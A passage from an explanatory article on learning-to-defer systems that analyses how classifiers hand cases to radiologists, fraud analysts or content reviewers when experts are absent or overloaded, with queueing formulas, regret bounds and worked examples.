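On the hard cases A's advantage is 0.20, so a four-hour wait is worthwhile if each hour of delay does less harm than 0.05 of an error. That may be true of a routine screening scan, but not of a suspected stroke.

A default action makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a scan has a 10% chance of showing a cancer, and missing a cancer is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall. Clearing the patient has an expected harm of 0.1 × 50, or 5, compared with 0.9 for recalling the patient. The hospital should recall the patient, even though nine in ten such recalls will be unnecessary and the recalls create work for someone later. System accuracy is a poor measure of this fallback because the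 unnecessary recalls count as errors.

### How a backlog builds up

Suppose the system defers 20 cases an hour and the only radiologist is away for four hours. When the radiologist returns, 80 cases are waiting. The radiologist can read 30 an hour, but 20 new ones keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only ten an hour and takes eight hours to clear. In general, if cases arrive at a rate λ, the expert reads them at a rate μ and the absence lasts T hours, the time to clear the backlog is

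λT / (μ − λ)

At 25 readings an hour the backlog would take 16 hours to clear, and at 20 it would never clear.

The absence therefore delays many more cases than the 80 that arrived during it. The system defers 240 cases over the full 12 hours. If the radiologist reads them in order, the first waits four hours, the last hardly waits, and the average wait is two hours.

The hospital can shorten the backlog by holding only some of the cases. Suppose the radiologist is right on 90% of the hard cases in each half, and the classifier is right on 85% of one half and 55% of the other. The classifier's average is the same 70%, but it could answer the first half during the absence and leave the second half for the radiologist.

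| During the four-hour absence | Errors on the 80 cases | Total waiting time, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every deferred case | 8 | 480 hours |
| Classifier answers the half it handles better | 10 | 160 hours |
| Classifier answers every case | 24 | None |

Splitting the cases removes two-thirds of the waiting and adds only two errors, but it requires the classifier's confidence to be reliable on the hard cases.

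### Whether joint training weakens the classifier

These calculations assume that the classifier still gets 70% of the hard cases right when A is away. If joint training has made the classifier specialise, as Leitão and colleagues warn, it may get fewer right. In the earlier example of a specialised classifier, losing A lowered system accuracy by 12.0 points instead of 6.0.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that joint training is unsuitable for real use. But the system defers cases partly because its classifier is weak on them, so even a classifier trained on every case will usually be weakest on the deferred ones. Joint training accounts only for any additional weakness on those cases.

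The size of that extra weakness depends on α, the weight that Mozannar and Sontag put on the class term when the expert was right. At a given x, the total weight on label k is

P(y = k, m ≠ y | x) + α · P(y = k, m = y | x)

With α = 1 this is the probability of label k, so the classifier learns from every case. With α = 0 the classifier learns only from the cases the expert gets wrong. Expert A is right on 270 of the 300 hard cases and 644 of the 700 easy ones. That leaves 30 hard cases and only 56 easy ones to learn from, even though the classifier is supposed to answer the easy cases itself. Setting α to 0 therefore suits an expert who is good at one group of cases and poor at another, as in Mozannar and Sontag's simulation. If the expert is good at everything, it discards most of the training data.

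With α at zero, even a classifier with unlimited capacity can learn the wrong answer. Suppose 80% of some type of scan are normal and 20% show a tumour, and the radiologist is right on 95% of the normal scans and 60% of the tumours. The weight on "normal" is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the weight on "tumour" is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, so the classifier learns to answer "tumour" every time. This does no harm while the radiologist is available, because the system defers these scans. When the radiologist is absent, the classifier gets 80% of them wrong. In this example, an α above about 0.06 prevents the problem.

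Lowering α also makes the system defer more. If the expert is equally accurate on every label, the ideal system defers when p is at least

c / (1 + (1 − α) · c)

where c is the probability of the most likely label. For c = 0.7, the threshold is 0.70 with α = 1, 0.52 with α = 0.5 and 0.41 with α = 0. A low α can therefore weaken the classifier while increasing the number of cases it would have to take over.

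The usual way of choosing α does not account for this risk. Mozannar and Sontag recommend trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best system accuracy on validation data, where the expert answers every deferred case. In their CIFAR-10 test with an expert who knew eight categories, the system scored 98.25% with α = 0.5 and 97.30% with α = 1. Those scores don't show which classifier would do better without the expert.

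Their other results don't settle the matter either. For their own method, they report the classifier's accuracy only on the images it kept. With the five-category expert and α = 1, it was right on 95.4% of those, compared with 92.5% for a classifier trained separately from a model of the expert. The joint classifier may have been better, or the joint system may have kept easier images.

Mozannar and Sontag report one accuracy over all images, about 86%, but it is not evidence that joint training harms the classifier. It comes from their version of Madras and colleagues' method, which prevents the rejector from influencing the classifier's training, so the classifier could not specialise. It was also measured about halfway through training, whereas an ordinary classifier scored 90.47% after full training.

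A hospital can measure the weakness by running the classifier on all its test cases with deferral switched off, which takes no expert time. If the result is poor, the hospital can train a second, ordinary classifier on the same images and labels and use it only when no expert is available. In the earlier example, using both classifiers this way would give 95.6% while A is present and 88.2% during an absence, the better figure in both situations. But the hospital would then have two models to test and maintain.

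### An expert with no record

A locum may be available to take cases but have no context set, which leaves L2D-Pop with no information about how good they are. Tailor and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the description of the expert with zeros, with the simulated experts' overlap setting q at 0.95. Coverage, the share of images the system kept instead of deferring, rose to nearly 99%. They call this a safe response to an unknown expert.

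Keeping every image for the classifier is safe only if the classifier is accurate enough. At q = 0.95, each simulated expert is right on about 96% of all images. If the classifier were right on 90%, accuracy would be about six points lower than if the system deferred every image to any expert in the population, known or unknown. With less accurate experts, keeping every image could be the better choice. The right decision depends on how the classifier compares with the average expert, and the system should make that comparison separately for each type of case.

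The test also doesn't show that L2D-Pop will always respond this way. Training never included an empty context set, so the network wasn't trained to keep cases when it received zeros. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that the neural process's behavior without a context set isn't guaranteed. They suggest training a second system for the average expert and using it for people with no record. The fine-tuning version of L2D-Pop needs no second system, because without examples it keeps the average expert's rule.

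### Learning while the pool changes

A hospital's pool of available radiologists can also change from one case to the next. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem under the name "sleeping experts". In a standard bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines and sees the payout only of the one chosen. In the sleeping version, some machines are unavailable in some rounds. A natural benchmark for the player is a strategy that keeps a fixed ranking of the machines and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. Dang and colleagues cite work on this problem by Kleinberg and colleagues (2010) and by Kanade and Steinke (2014). Dang and colleagues also take the individual case into account, so the best choice can depend on the scan as well as on who is available.

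Their online method, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, learns from one case at a time:

1. The system receives a case and a list of the experts who are available.
2. It gives a linear score to every label and every available expert. It leaves absent experts out, so their scores cannot affect the choice.
3. It usually takes the option with the highest score. With probability γ, it picks one of the available options at random instead.
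4. It receives bandit feedback, meaning that it learns only whether the chosen label or expert was right. If it gave a wrong label, it doesn't learn the correct one.
5. It updates the scores. A result from an option that it had little chance of choosing counts for more, so that the estimates are right on average.

The random choices let the system discover that an expert it rarely consults has improved, or that one who has just returned is good at a particular kind of case. In the general version of the method, γ starts at one half, then falls as t^(−1/3), where t is the case number. It reaches 10% at case 1,000 and 1% at case 1,000,000. The system makes about 148 random choices in its first 1,000 cases.

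The system can choose labels at random as well as experts, and random labels would be unacceptable in medicine. Around case 1,000, a system with seven possible diagnoses and two available radiologists would give about 8% of patients a randomly chosen diagnosis. A hospital that eventually learns each patient's true diagnosis doesn't need to try labels at random, because it can check afterwards whether any label would have been right. The only exploration it would need is sending some extra cases to radiologists.

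### What the regret bounds guarantee

Regret is the difference between the system's total loss over T cases and that of the best fixed rule, chosen with hindsight, that also uses only available experts. The loss is one for a wrong label from the classifier. For an expert it combines errors with a consultation fee. Dang and colleagues state in the conference abstract that, for n labels and n_e experts, regret grows no faster than

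(n + n_e) · T^(2/3)

in general, and no faster than

(n + n_e) · √T

under a low-noise condition. The average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero. To halve it, the system needs eight times as many cases under the general bound and four times as many under the low-noise one.

A later version of the paper gives the same dependence on T but a larger factor in front. With N = n + n_e, the general bound becomes

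(B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3)

where B limits the size of the weights in the linear scores and ρ, which is at least one, limits the size of the inputs. Take seven diagnoses and three radiologists, so that N is 10, and set B to 10 as well, which the paper shows is enough to represent the ideal scores for any single case. Ignoring the constant factor that such bounds leave out, the bound drops below T only after about 32 million cases. Until then it guarantees nothing, because regret can't exceed T anyway. At 100 cases a day, that would take over 860 years. The real regret may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

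The bound also requires a zero minimizability gap, which means that a single set of linear scores must achieve the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case, whoever is available. This is unlikely to hold for real scans. The proof also requires that excess surrogate loss translate directly into excess real loss, which is true of the surrogate used if the set of possible scores is rich enough.

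The later version's √T bound assumes that one option has nearly all of the total "score" on every case. A label's score is its probability, and an expert's score is one minus their expected cost. The labels' scores sum to one and no expert's score can exceed one, so an expert can never have more than half of the total. The assumption requires the top option to have at least three-quarters, and more as T grows, so it can hold only if the best option is always a label and every available expert is almost always wrong. When T is 10,000, the available experts' scores can add up to only about 0.01. The faster rate therefore applies only where deferral is never worthwhile. Dang and colleagues call the assumption theoretical and do not claim that their experiments meet it.

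A stricter test than comparison with a fixed rule would allow a different rule for each combination of available experts, but ten experts have 1,024 combinations. The theory also assumes that experts' availability doesn't depend on the system's random choices. This assumption fits days off and shift changes, but not a radiologist who is busy because the system has just sent them 20 scans.

### Tests with drifting availability

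In their experiments, Dang and colleagues started each expert with a 70% chance of being available and let that chance drift randomly from case to case. One test used 100,000 news articles in four categories. Three simulated experts each classified two categories perfectly and guessed on the other two. In the hardest version, the experts' areas of knowledge also changed gradually, so that the first expert moved from categories 1 and 2 to categories 3 and 4.

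The system's accuracy rose during the run and the experts it consulted were usually right, so it was still matching articles to people as availability and skill changed. In a separate test on artificial data, accuracy was slightly lower with drifting availability than with every expert always present. The researchers used a different schedule for the random choices in the experiments, with γ falling as 10/√t, which gives about 6,100 random choices over 100,000 articles. They also changed how the method updates its scores, so the regret bounds do not cover the version they tested.

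Only one test used human answers, which came from the three pooled groups of CIFAR-10H workers, and it kept availability fixed. The researchers added noise to the images and errors to the answers. With the added errors, each group was right about 44% of the time. The comparison system classified an image itself if its classifier was at least 50% confident and otherwise picked an expert at random.

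| | Online method | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| System accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Images sent to experts | 95% | 55% |
| Accuracy on images not sent to experts | about 14% | about 88% |

The last row follows from the published accuracies and deferral rates. The online method chose experts much better than the random rule, but it hardly used its own classifier. Guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time, so many of its few direct answers may have been random exploration. If all three groups had become unavailable, the online method would have had little to fall back on, while the confidence rule would still have answered well on the 45% of images it already handled alone.

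### When the experts are present but overloaded

Waiting times rise steeply as the number of deferrals approaches what the experts can handle. If cases arrive at random and reading times vary, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

λ / (μ · (μ − λ))

If a radiologist can read 30 cases an hour and receives 20, each case waits four minutes on average. If the radiologist receives 28 an hour, the average wait is 28 minutes. A new deferral rule that sends 40% more cases would therefore make the average wait seven times as long, even if it made a better choice for each case considered separately.

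Alves and colleagues argue that a fixed charge for each consultation can't deal with shifts and days off, because training builds in the charge and availability changes afterwards. Their method, DeCCaF, applies the limits at the time of use. It has three parts:

- A classifier estimates the probability that a case, such as a purchase that triggered a fraud alert, is fraudulent.
- A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on that case. One model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it needs only one analyst's answer per training case.
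- An optimiser assigns a batch of cases to the classifier and the analysts so as to minimise the total expected cost of errors, without exceeding anyone's capacity.

Optimising over a batch can give a different result from choosing the best analyst for each case. Suppose two analysts each have time for one more alert. The first has a 95% chance of being right on alert X and a 90% chance on alert Y. The second has a 90% chance on X and a 60% chance on Y. Giving X to the first analyst, who is better at it, leaves Y to the second, for an expected total of 1.55 right answers. Swapping the alerts raises the total to 1.80.

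An absent analyst has a capacity of zero, so the optimiser spreads that person's cases over the rest of the team and the classifier, without any retraining. The quality of the result still depends on how well the second model estimates the performance of the colleagues who step in. Leitão and colleagues warn that records from non-random assignments may not generalise. If one analyst has handled nearly all the gift-card fraud, the system will have few examples from which to estimate how well others would handle it when that analyst is away. Occasionally giving such cases to other analysts would supply the examples.

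Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, each with a workload limit. Across the scenarios, it lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The simulated analysts' errors depended on the details of each case, which is more realistic than simulating an expert who is perfect on certain categories. The result still doesn't show how real analysts would perform when they take on a colleague's cases.

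DeCCaF needs a batch of cases and a known expert capacity. But on a social media platform, posts arrive continuously and the number of reviewers varies over the day. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts each. Platforms commonly remove posts whose estimated harm is above a fixed threshold, keep those below a second, lower threshold, and send the rest to reviewers. Because the thresholds are fixed, reviewers get more posts than they can handle at busy times. At quiet times, they sit idle while the AI makes mistakes they could have corrected.

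Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, compares the benefit of a review with the length of the queue. For a post of type k, let r_k be the expected loss per hour without a review, assuming the platform takes the better of its two default actions, keeping the post or removing it. Let ℓ_k be the number of hours for which people will view the post, and Q_k the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The system requests a review when

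β · r_k · ℓ_k > Q_k

where β sets how much errors matter compared with delay. If r_k is 0.2, ℓ_k is 24 and β is 10, the system sends posts of this type to reviewers until 48 are waiting. After that, new ones get the default action until the queue shrinks. Types of post for which a mistake would do more harm have a higher limit.

Lykouris and Weng proved that this rule handles long-lived posts much better than relying on only the AI or only the reviewers. If the longest viewing time becomes 100 times as long, the average regret of those two policies grows at least 100-fold, while the bound on BACID's regret grows tenfold. No deterministic policy can improve on that square-root growth. In simulations, BACID also did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue, including some that adapt to changing numbers of posts and reviewers.

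A congested system also learns more slowly. The AI improves its estimates using labels from reviews, so it learns nothing from a post that is never reviewed, and a long queue delays the labels for the rest. Lykouris and Weng's learning version of the rule therefore gives priority to a post whose label would be especially useful. It allows only one such post in the queue at a time, which keeps this exploration from using up the reviewers' capacity.

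Their model assumes that a reviewer always discovers a post's true harm, however busy the day has been. If overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, each extra post in the queue reduces accuracy as well as adding delay, and the limits should be lower than those the rule sets. FALCON allows for this kind of fatigue, but it limits the total number of deferrals rather than the length of a queue. A hospital whose radiologists both tire and fall behind would have to account for both.
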